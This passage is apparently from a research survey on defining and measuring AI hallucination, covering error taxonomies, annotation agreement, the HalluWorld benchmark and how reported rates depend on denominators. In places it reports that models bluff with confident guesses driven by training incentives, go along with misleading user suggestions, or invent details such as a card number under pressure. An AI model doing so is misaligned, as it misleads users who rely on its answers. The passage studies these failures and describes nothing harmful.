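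Jin and colleagues argue that different errors need different remedies. Examining the image again can often help a model correct a misidentified object, but it won't repair a faulty inference. They tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, four rounds of feedback on its answers to 733 questions. The model initially got 68.8% right. Only warning it that the answer might be wrong raised this to 76.8%, and marking the wrong passages raised it to 77.6%. Also naming the type of each error raised it to 79.4%, and adding explanations raised it to 81.2%. The type labels and the instructions attached to them therefore produced about 13 more correct answers than marking alone. This gives some support for sorting errors by type when correcting a model's answers, but it doesn't settle whether an arithmetic mistake and an invented surfboard should both be called hallucinations.

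The boundaries between types also differ between schemes. Jin and colleagues class a wrong number as a numerical attribute, but Chen and colleagues put it at the object level, together with wrong objects. An "object hallucination" rate under Chen and colleagues' scheme would therefore include miscounts, which CHAIR ignores. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. They call this a factuality error because recognising a landmark requires knowledge of the world, while Rani and colleagues would call it a geographic erratum.

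### An annotation guide from August 2026

The most detailed recent rules come from Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* They built a collection of 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced 18,400. People wrote another 400 with deliberate mistakes, and each was translated into the other three languages, giving 1,600 human-written answers and translations in all.

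They define hallucination as content that the image contradicts or doesn't support. They judge whether an answer is correct, not whether it is complete, so omissions don't count. Under the annotation guide, an answer is also at fault if it is "more specific than it should be" given the image. Annotators mark as few characters as they can and choose a type for each marked passage.

| Type | Rule | Example from the guide |
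|---|---|---|
| Invention | The thing is not in the image at all | "a dog nearby" when no dog is visible |
| Mischaracterization | The thing is in the image, but the description is wrong | a blue shirt described as green |
| OCR problem | The answer misreads visible text | "SHOP" for a sign that reads "STOP" |
| Miscounting | The quantity is wrong | "three people" when only two are visible |

A fifth type, "Other", is for anything else, and annotators should use it sparingly. In borderline cases, the guide treats a wrong number read from a sign as an OCR problem, not a miscount, and text from a sign that doesn't exist as an invention.

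Claims that annotators cannot verify from the image generally count as hallucinations. The guide's example is "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach, and the guide makes no exception for a guess that happens to be right. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Annotators should also mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless the image makes his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class.

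These rules depend on what the annotator knows. Most people recognise the Eiffel Tower, but someone who grew up near the beach in a photo might also recognise that beach. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's background can affect what seems inferable. They considered such cases while developing the scheme and chose to rely on the general definition rather than add a category for them.

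Hedged claims are harder to classify. The paper says expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" should not count as hallucinations, because hedging is desirable. This could suggest that "It might be Thailand" is exempt. But the guide tells annotators to leave the hedging words unmarked and judge the claim underneath, so they should mark "Thailand". Since the annotators worked from the guide, the data should follow the stricter rule. Mickus and colleagues also used a model to preselect some of the answers. The model's instructions define hallucination only as information that contradicts the image, and include no rule about hedging or about facts such as the country.

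Three annotators judged nearly every answer. To measure whether they agreed that an answer contained a hallucination, Mickus and colleagues used a score that is equivalent to

agreement = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of judgements that differ)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for answers written by people. Pairs of annotators therefore disagreed on about 30% of the random answers and about 22% of the human-written ones. The people writing answers had instructions to include one discoverable mistake of one type, so the 0.41 score is the better guide to ordinary output. Among the models' answers, agreement varied by language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese.

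Annotators who agree that an answer is wrong may still count its hallucinations differently. In one example, a model answered a question about a black sheep by describing it grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as invention, but one marked four separate passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole answer as a single passage.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition that uses the same types and treats such disagreement as information. Entrants must estimate the probability that each character of an answer belongs to a hallucinated passage. A passage that only one annotator in three marked can have a probability of one third, without anyone having to decide whether it is a hallucination.

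Jin and colleagues ran a smaller check on their twelve types, in which three annotators reviewed the labels on 100 examples. Pairs of annotators agreed on 66% to 76% of the examples. They usually agreed that a passage was wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type, such as whether a wrong number came from misperception or miscalculation. Using more types gives a developer more detail, but it also adds distinctions that annotators can disagree about.

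### When the detail is missing

An evaluator can avoid arguments about what an image supports by using images that don't support any specific answer. For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 artificial images that each lack the detail a question asks for, such as a clock without hands or an access card with illegible text. Any specific answer counts as a hallucination, but refusing, pointing out that the detail is missing or expressing suitable uncertainty does not.

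This rule also removes lucky guesses. If a generated image shows a clock without hands, no answer about the time can be right. But a model shown a photograph of a real beach may correctly guess which country the beach is in.

Hong and colleagues tested three small open models with five levels of pressure, from a neutral question to a hostile command that forbade refusal. Hallucination did not rise steadily with the pressure. In their access card example, the model first answered that it couldn't read the text. At the fourth level, which demanded an answer in a fixed format, it invented a complete card number. At the fifth it refused, which Hong and colleagues attribute to safety training that makes the model refuse when the language is hostile. The model hallucinated in this example by answering when it should have abstained, and changing the wording of the request was enough to cause this.

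*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats failure to refuse as a separate type of "instruction" hallucination, alongside sycophancy, which is going along with a user's misleading suggestion. In its tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 25.9 for object hallucinations and 98 for failure to refuse, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse. A test such as POPE, which checks only whether objects are present, would not detect the second problem.

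### One caption of a beach

Suppose a photograph taken in Thailand shows two people and a dog under an umbrella on a beach. Nothing in the picture identifies the country or shows why the people are there. A model writes, "Three people, perhaps on holiday, sit under an umbrella with a dog and a surfboard on a beach in Thailand."

The table shows which parts of the caption each scheme counts as hallucination. For question-based tests, it assumes that the model's answers match its caption. Li and colleagues found that this was usually true of MiniGPT-4. When it had named an object in a caption, it later answered "yes" when asked about that object in 961 of 1,034 cases.

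| Scheme | "Three" | "a surfboard" | "Thailand" | "perhaps on holiday" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR (2018) | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| POPE (2023), with a question about the surfboard | not tested | yes | not tested | not tested | 1 |
| Eight types (2024) | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Twelve types (2026) | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Annotation guide (August 2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
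| The same guide, if hedged claims were exempt | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Missing-detail rule (2026), with a question about the country | not tested | not tested | yes | not tested | 1 |

*HallusionBench* has no row because it supplies its own images and questions. A similar question about the number of people could still reveal the wrong count.

CHAIR finds four objects (person, umbrella, dog and surfboard), of which only the surfboard is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/4 and CHAIRs is 1. The missing-detail rule also gives one hallucination, but it is the country rather than the surfboard. Some of the other entries involve judgement. For example, of the eight types, contextual guessing fits the surfboard best, although Rani and colleagues define it as adding unrelated elements and a surfboard is related to a beach.

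If the model had written "Vietnam", the totals for the eight and twelve types would rise from two to three, because the guess would be wrong. The total under the annotation guide would stay at four. Annotators who follow the guide don't need to find out where the photograph was taken, which makes the rule practical for thousands of images. But their labels can't distinguish a model that usually guesses the right country from one that usually guesses the wrong one. Marking the country as "unknown", which Liu and colleagues' definition allows, would distinguish the guess from the surfboard but wouldn't show whether the guess was right. To check that, an evaluator would need a second reference, such as the location that the camera recorded.

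## Can one definition cover every task?

Checking a caption against a photograph and checking a birthday against public records are much the same task with different references. Liu and colleagues base a general definition of hallucination on this similarity, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that every earlier definition assumes some source of truth, usually without naming it. Their definition turns these assumptions into settings that an evaluator must choose before calling anything a hallucination.

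### The settings

- **W, the reference world**, is a record of what counts as true. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of instructions and events, and rules for which combinations of the two can occur. In chess, these are the positions, the moves that led to them and the rules of the game.
- **V, the view**, is the part of W that the model can see, such as the current position without the earlier moves.
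- **P, the conflict policy**, determines which source wins when two disagree.
- **C(y)** is the set of claims in an output y that a user can observe.
- **T, the truth function**, gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unknown.

For an input x, the definition is then

y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false

One false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model has to name the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won for his novels about alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the answer is a hallucination. The model had no document to consult, so V is empty, but W still contains the Nobel records. V helps explain why a model made a mistake and whether it could have avoided it, but it isn't part of the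 final test.

### Holmes's address under two policies

Changing only the conflict policy can reverse a verdict. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the user's passage gives an address for Holmes, but the model answers that he has none. The table gives the verdicts on this answer and on the one the model could have copied from the passage, assuming W contains both the passage and general knowledge about the world.

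| Conflict policy | "Holmes has no real address" | "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" |
|---|---|---|
| The passage overrides general knowledge | false, so a hallucination | true |
| General knowledge overrides the passage | true | false, so a hallucination |

The second policy has an awkward result, because few people would call "221B Baker Street" a hallucination. They would take the question to be about the stories, where the address is correct, and could accept both answers without conflict. So an evaluator has to decide what the question is about before ranking the sources.

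### A button that isn't there

Liu and colleagues apply the same test to agents, which are models that operate software. A user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the only buttons on the page are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click an element called "submit-btn" and says it will now click the Submit button to complete the payment. Here W is the page's code, and P ranks the page above the instruction. The claim that a Submit button exists is false, so the agent has hallucinated, even though the user mentioned the button first.

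In a planning error, by contrast, the agent reads the page correctly but takes the wrong action, for example by clicking "Cancel" when it is supposed to pay. This distinction is useful to a developer because a clearer description of the page might stop an agent from inventing buttons, but it wouldn't help one that already reads the page correctly.

A single definition is hard to apply to agents that operate web pages, because a click doesn't state anything and the evaluator has to work out what it implies. If an agent that is supposed to complete a payment clicks "Cancel" without comment, that looks like a planning error. If it first writes "Cancel will complete the payment", it has made a false claim about the page, which counts as a hallucination. An agent that explains its actions could therefore have a higher hallucination rate than a silent one that makes the same mistakes.

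### What HalluWorld measured

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a benchmark on the definition in May 2026. It uses three kinds of world in which a program can record the full state:

- *Gridworlds* are simple maps of rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. There are 839 questions on 33 levels.
- *Chess* has 350 questions. Most concern positions from real puzzles, after 14 more random legal moves so that remembered openings are little help.
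- *Terminal* has 529 questions about records of an agent's work on 110 software tasks, such as which command changed a file.

They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and several open models, some both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows six of the results. Each figure is the percentage of questions the model got wrong, which they report as its hallucination rate. The last column covers only the terminal questions about the limits of the evidence.

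| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal | Terminal, uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 62.9 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

The best models rarely made mistakes about visible things. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of the questions about them, but on 25.3% of those about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood would cover next. Reasoning didn't always help with the cause-and-effect questions, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on them from 20.1% to 25.2%.

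Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 greatly in chess, where the model got 48.3% of the questions wrong without it. Many of the chess questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of those wrong. Liu and colleagues caution that part of the gap between reasoning models and the others comes from different token limits. In the terminal test, for example, reasoning models could produce 16,384 tokens and the others only 256.

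The definition is most useful when one setting changes and the others stay fixed. In a test that varied V, GPT-5.5 saw the same gridworld states in two ways. It got 40.7% of the questions wrong when it saw the states by themselves, and 27.4% when they came up during a conversation about moving through the map. Another test put two sources in conflict by adding a line of chess notation that had two pieces swapped relative to the drawing of the board. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. Comparisons like these are hard to make with a benchmark built on a fixed set of news articles.

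I'm less convinced by their conclusion that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning even when the rules are accurate. On one test level, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). But in the full results for that level, only five of the 15 models and settings did worse with the board, while eight did better and two did the same.

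The terminal answers are also less certain than the chess answers, which come from a chess engine. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions from records of the files and rated how answerable each one was, so any misreading could have ended up in the answer key.

### Claims that nobody can check

Under the formal definition, an unknown claim isn't a hallucination. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital false and the population unknown. If the model had given only the population, its output would not have counted as a hallucination, although that number has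 no more basis than the capital.

Many older definitions would have counted it as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues counted the unsupported "2016" in the London summary, and Mickus and colleagues count "Thailand" for a generic beach. Liu and colleagues say their definition covers the earlier ones, so it should be able to give the same results.

Neither obvious setting of W gives Maynez and colleagues' verdict on the London summary. If W contains only the article, "2016" is unknown, and if W also contains the public record, "2016" is true. To get their verdict, an evaluator has to add a rule that the article is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues use such a rule in an example about a company's earnings, where the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events".

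That preserves the older verdict, but the evaluator now has to call a true statement about the election false. It also gives contradictions and unsupported additions the same label, so the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination disappears.

One gridworld level in *HalluWorld* has four sealed rooms that the model never sees. The simulator stores their contents, so any claim about them is true or false in the world (W), and a correct guess wouldn't be a hallucination under the formal definition. But the level tests whether the model abstains, so a correct guess would presumably count as an error. The benchmark would then be checking the answer against what the model could see (V) instead of W.

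This seems a sensible way to test an agent that might delete files based on a guess, and Liu and colleagues do mention "unknown facts must be treated as such" as a possible policy. But this rule differs from their definition. To derive it from their definition, an evaluator would have to read every unqualified statement as also claiming that the available evidence settles the matter.

They say that in the terminal results, even the best models hallucinate on about a quarter of the questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine". However, both uncertainty questions they print as examples have the answer "contradicted", so the evidence does settle them. The 23.1% in the table may therefore include some ordinary mistakes as well as overclaiming.

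### What the output leaves out

The article about the company's earnings says that revenue was $2.1 billion, that analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and that the share price fell 8%. A summary that gave only the revenue would omit facts important to an investor, but it would contain no false claim and so no hallucination, and the same is true of an empty summary.

Liu and colleagues write that a model with an imperfect picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. That is a reasonable way to use the word, as long as nobody takes a low hallucination rate as proof that a system is useful.

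Half-truths are more of a problem because the formal definition covers claims "expressed" in the output, but elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues refer to claims that the output implies. Van Deemter's weather forecast, which leaves out a hurricane, expresses nothing false but implies that no hurricane is coming. Whether it hallucinates depends on which wording the evaluator follows. Choosing W, V and P doesn't settle this, so the evaluator also needs a rule for extracting claims.

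A related difficulty is that some errors do far more damage than others, which is why Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. If a program's summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient could get the wrong care. Wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't affect the care. Under the one-false-claim rule, both summaries count equally as hallucinations. Since Liu and colleagues label each claim separately, an evaluator could weight the claims by severity, but the weights would have to come from outside the definition.

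### False beliefs and confident guesses

The most serious problem with the proposal is that its formal test does not match its definition. Liu and colleagues define "hallucination" as an error that comes from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude planning errors, and also incentive errors, in which a model gives a confident answer because of its training or the prompt, even though it may internally represent that answer as uncertain. But their test checks only whether the output contains a false claim. If a model wrongly answers "Haruki Murakami won," the test counts a hallucination whether the model had stored the wrong winner or had answered confidently despite its uncertainty.

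If Kalai and colleagues are right that the usual tests reward guessing, then DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays, a standard example of hallucination, look like errors caused by incentives. Liu and colleagues' explanation would then exclude them, even though the formula in the same paper includes them.

The paper contains both positions. It describes hallucinations as the errors that "correspond to incorrect beliefs about the reference world", but elsewhere says that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. On the project's web page, *HalluWorld*, DegenAI Labs promises benchmarks that separate hallucination from "incentive-driven overconfidence". But the terminal test has 107 questions designed to catch overclaiming and counts failures on them as hallucinations.

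Liu and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that many applications depend on how a model's statements or actions compare with a known database or log, not on its internal representations. I think this is a good argument for a test that uses only outputs. It is also an argument for dropping the claim about beliefs, since such a test can't establish what the model believed. *HalluWorld* acknowledges that its questions measure only stated beliefs and suggests future work on the models' internal workings.

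Asking the model again gives some evidence about what lies behind an answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose rewording a question about ten times without adding hints, and also varying the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words. They then sort wrong answers into three groups:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The model had the knowledge but didn't use it.
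- If every version gets a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, it is a *confabulation*.
- If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, they don't count it as a hallucination.

If the model that named Murakami correctly answers "Jon Fosse" when the question is reworded, its first answer is hard to attribute to a false belief. If it instead replies "I don't know" when the instructions invite that reply, the first answer looks more like an incentive error. A false belief fits best when the model gives a confident wrong answer every time, although ten different wrong names would suggest a gap in its knowledge more than a belief about who won.

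These labels have practical value. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods for correcting answers worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But one more rewording can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion. The labels can also conflict with what the user saw. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, but their scheme doesn't count a user's confident "Murakami" as one if the model would have admitted doubt under another instruction.

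Liu and colleagues' definition leaves out confidence, which many researchers think matters. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, though only four said they had done so in their own work. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) also reserve the word for confident errors, and call a wrong answer with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

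They argue that requiring models to avoid every error would make them much less useful. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and has a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it could hedge instead, users would still get those answers with a warning.

It isn't clear whether "Perhaps Murakami won" counts as a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition. An evaluator who extracts the claim "Murakami won" would count it as one, but an evaluator who extracts "Murakami may have won" might not.

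The two proposals also differ in how they treat what the model believes. Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal uncertainty, so they hope to prevent bluffs. Liu and colleagues' explanation doesn't count bluffs as hallucinations. When a model is truly confident and wrong, Yona and colleagues call the error an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix, while Liu and colleagues treat it as the central case of hallucination.

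### Has the dispute just moved?

A sceptic could say that the definition settles very little, because all the old disagreements become disagreements about how to choose W and P. Two researchers who disagree about Holmes, for example, would choose different policies.

Liu and colleagues would probably agree with much of that. They say they don't want to proclaim one true definition, and they present their proposal as a common template in which everyone has to state their assumptions. When someone claims that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%", they want readers to be able to see what the figure measures. The template helps with this. The two researchers can use it to find out that they disagree about a policy and not about what the model did, but they can't use it to decide which policy is right for a particular user.

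The template also doesn't cover every definition. It can represent Bang and colleagues' view of outdated facts by making the training data the reference world, in which case Tokyo is an acceptable answer to where the latest Summer Olympics were held. But it can't represent confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define it, because that depends on whether the answer changes when someone repeats the question. It also can't represent definitions that require a plausible or confident tone, because W, V and P describe only sources of truth.

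Tests based on the template may also be unfair, because a model that doesn't know the policy can fail simply because it relies on the wrong source. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the policy to the model before testing it. They also suggest future tests in which the model must discover the policy by interacting with the user. In the Holmes example, the model could ask whether the user means the stories or the real London.

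## How much does a reported hallucination rate depend on the definition?

Two evaluators can agree about every false claim in a set of answers and still publish very different hallucination rates, because they can divide the errors by different totals. For example, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of its new models, gives hallucination rates of 40% and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The first is a share of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, and the second is a share of the claims it made in reply to typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search available.

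### Wrong out of what?

The 40% comes from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. A model can answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Kalai and colleagues use two other models' SimpleQA results to show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right, slightly more than the 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

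OpenAI divides the wrong answers by all the questions. An evaluator could also divide them by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it did not get right. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the three results are

wrong ÷ all questions = 26 ÷ 100 = 26%

wrong ÷ attempted = 26 ÷ (22 + 26) = 54%

wrong ÷ not right = 26 ÷ (26 + 52) = 33%

The table adds three more models from the system card. Their abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100%. The published figures are rounded, so the calculated ones could be off by a point or two.

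| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

Whether the hallucination rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones can change which model looks better. Over all questions, gpt-5-thinking has a higher rate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (40% against 26%), but its rate is lower over attempted questions (42% against 54%). GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking-mini have the same rate on attempted questions, although GPT-4o gave twice as many wrong answers.

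The three rates suit different uses. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong, and by that measure an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini is more likely to be wrong than right. Someone planning to send the model a thousand questions can use the share of all questions it got wrong to predict how many false answers to expect. The third rate, the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't answer correctly, is closest to the view that guessing is what makes an error a hallucination, though it also counts errors the model learned from its training data and repeats with no uncertainty.

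### How GPT-5.5 got a rate of 86%

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this last total in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the benchmark, with 57% of the questions answered correctly. The newsletter writer karozieminski reported its hallucination rate as 86%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all the questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of those the model didn't answer correctly. The benchmark then had 6,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5 answered about 3,420 of them correctly. Of the remaining 2,580, it got about 2,220 wrong, and it partly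 answered or abstained on the other 360 or so. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all the questions. This fits its net score of 20, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

The newest results show the same gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads Artificial Analysis' current list with 79% right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. These figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-5.5, because version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

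The model's rate is 57% even though it is wrong on only one question in eight, partly because it answers so many questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Then suppose it comes to answer 30 of those 40 correctly, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 50, 10, 40 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 10% | 10% |
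| Wrong, of attempted | 17% | 11% |
| Wrong, of those not right | 20% | 50% |

The model has only improved, but one rate stays the same, one falls and one more than doubles. Artificial Analysis says its rate measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. The increase fits that description because the model now abstains on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer. A reader who takes "hallucination rate" to mean the chance of getting a false answer would wrongly conclude that false answers had become more likely.

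A model can also get a very low rate without knowing much. On the current list, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, but a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is next with 8%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis list, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but its net score would also be 0, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 67, so readers need both measures.

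When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Anthropic's models did well overall because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions mainly to accuracy. Developers therefore had good reason to prefer different measures, and each could have quoted a true figure from the same test that made its own models look good.

### Claims and whole responses

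SimpleQA answers are short enough to mark as right or wrong. For longer answers, an evaluator can report the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain an error, much as CHAIR has one ratio for objects and another for captions. OpenAI reported both for GPT-5, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a model with web access as the grader. The first three columns of figures below come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's system card. The last column is calculated from them.

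| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

If every claim has the same probability p of being false, and a response makes n claims, then

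chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a response with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, one with 20 claims has an 18% chance, and one with 100 claims has a 63% chance. For gpt-5-thinking, the 7.2 correct claims in a response make up 95.5% of the total, so a response has about 7.5 claims. Under the same assumption of independence, its chance of containing an error is 1 − 0.955^7.5, or 29%.

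The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in a response doesn't make another more likely. Real errors probably cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong, and the next biography may be perfect. If every response has 7.5 claims and 4.5% of all claims are false, responses average about one error for every three. If no response had more than one error, 34% of responses would contain an error. If all the errors were in responses where every claim was false, only 4.5% would. So when responses are equally long and both rates count the same errors, the rate per response can't be lower than the rate per claim, and it is usually much higher.

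OpenAI's two figures for gpt-5-thinking are nearly equal, but they count different errors. The rate per claim includes minor errors, while the rate per response includes only responses with at least one major error. If errors were independent, 4.8% of responses would have a major error if about one error in seven were major. Clustering of errors in the same responses could also help explain why the rate per response isn't higher, and we can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

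Whether errors are counted per claim or per response also changes how large an improvement appears. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of incorrect claims and 78% fewer responses with a major error. Both rates also depend on answer length. If one of an answer's five claims is false, its claim-level rate is 20%, and adding fifteen obvious truths lowers this to 5% without removing the error. A model can lower its rate per response by making fewer claims, which is a reason to publish the number of correct claims as well. For example, gpt-5-main had a lower error rate than GPT-4o but also gave about 13% fewer correct claims per response.

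When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said that rates per claim are far lower than rates per response because most responses contain many claims. The news site Aigazine reports rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and new figures of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses for the older GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chart had shown 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking.

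If Aigazine copied the numbers correctly, GPT-5's rate per claim fell by three quarters between August and December, while its rate per response rose by half. OpenAI described the two measures in nearly the same words both times. A change in the prompts or the grader seems a likelier explanation than an update to GPT-5. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, but an update that removed most false claims would be unlikely to put major errors into more responses. Whatever the cause, comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% from December with GPT-5's 4.5% from August shows an 82% improvement, while comparing the two models' December figures shows 27%.

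### Different tests under one word

What a hallucination rate measures depends heavily on whether the model can search the web. In Liu and colleagues' terms, search changes the model's view but not the reference world. Without search, a test measures what the model remembers and whether it abstains when it doesn't remember. With search, it also measures whether the model finds a good page and reports it correctly. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five areas, including law and tax, but only with search turned on. A developer whose product runs the model without search can't rely on that figure.

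The GPT-5 card reports tests of longer answers with and without search. OpenAI took prompts from two public collections, one of which asks for biographies, and used o3 as the grader. The grader listed the claims in each answer, looked them up in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in both conditions. Because o3 also graded its own answers, it might have favoured them, but that would be expected to produce the opposite result.

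Automatic graders also make errors. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people check claims that its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with an error rate of one in twenty-two. Comparing two models with the same grader is safer than relying on the absolute value of either rate, as long as the grader's mistakes don't favour one of them.

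The choice of prompts can matter as much as the definition. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, OpenAI used three sets of difficult prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results don't reflect how often errors occur in normal use. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial prompts, and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

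That update also changed what counts as a faulty response. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI counted responses with at least one major error, but in the update it counts responses with any factual error, however small. A chart combining the 2025 and 2026 figures would mix the two definitions and make the newer models look worse than they are.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses prompts that users have flagged, and measures both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user complained about. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Avoiding the flagged error is easier than avoiding all errors, because a model that gives a new wrong birthday at each attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did, avoids the flagged date and is still wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements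 on both measures, which were largest when the model had very little time to reason. Comparisons of hallucination rates therefore also need to match the amount of reasoning.

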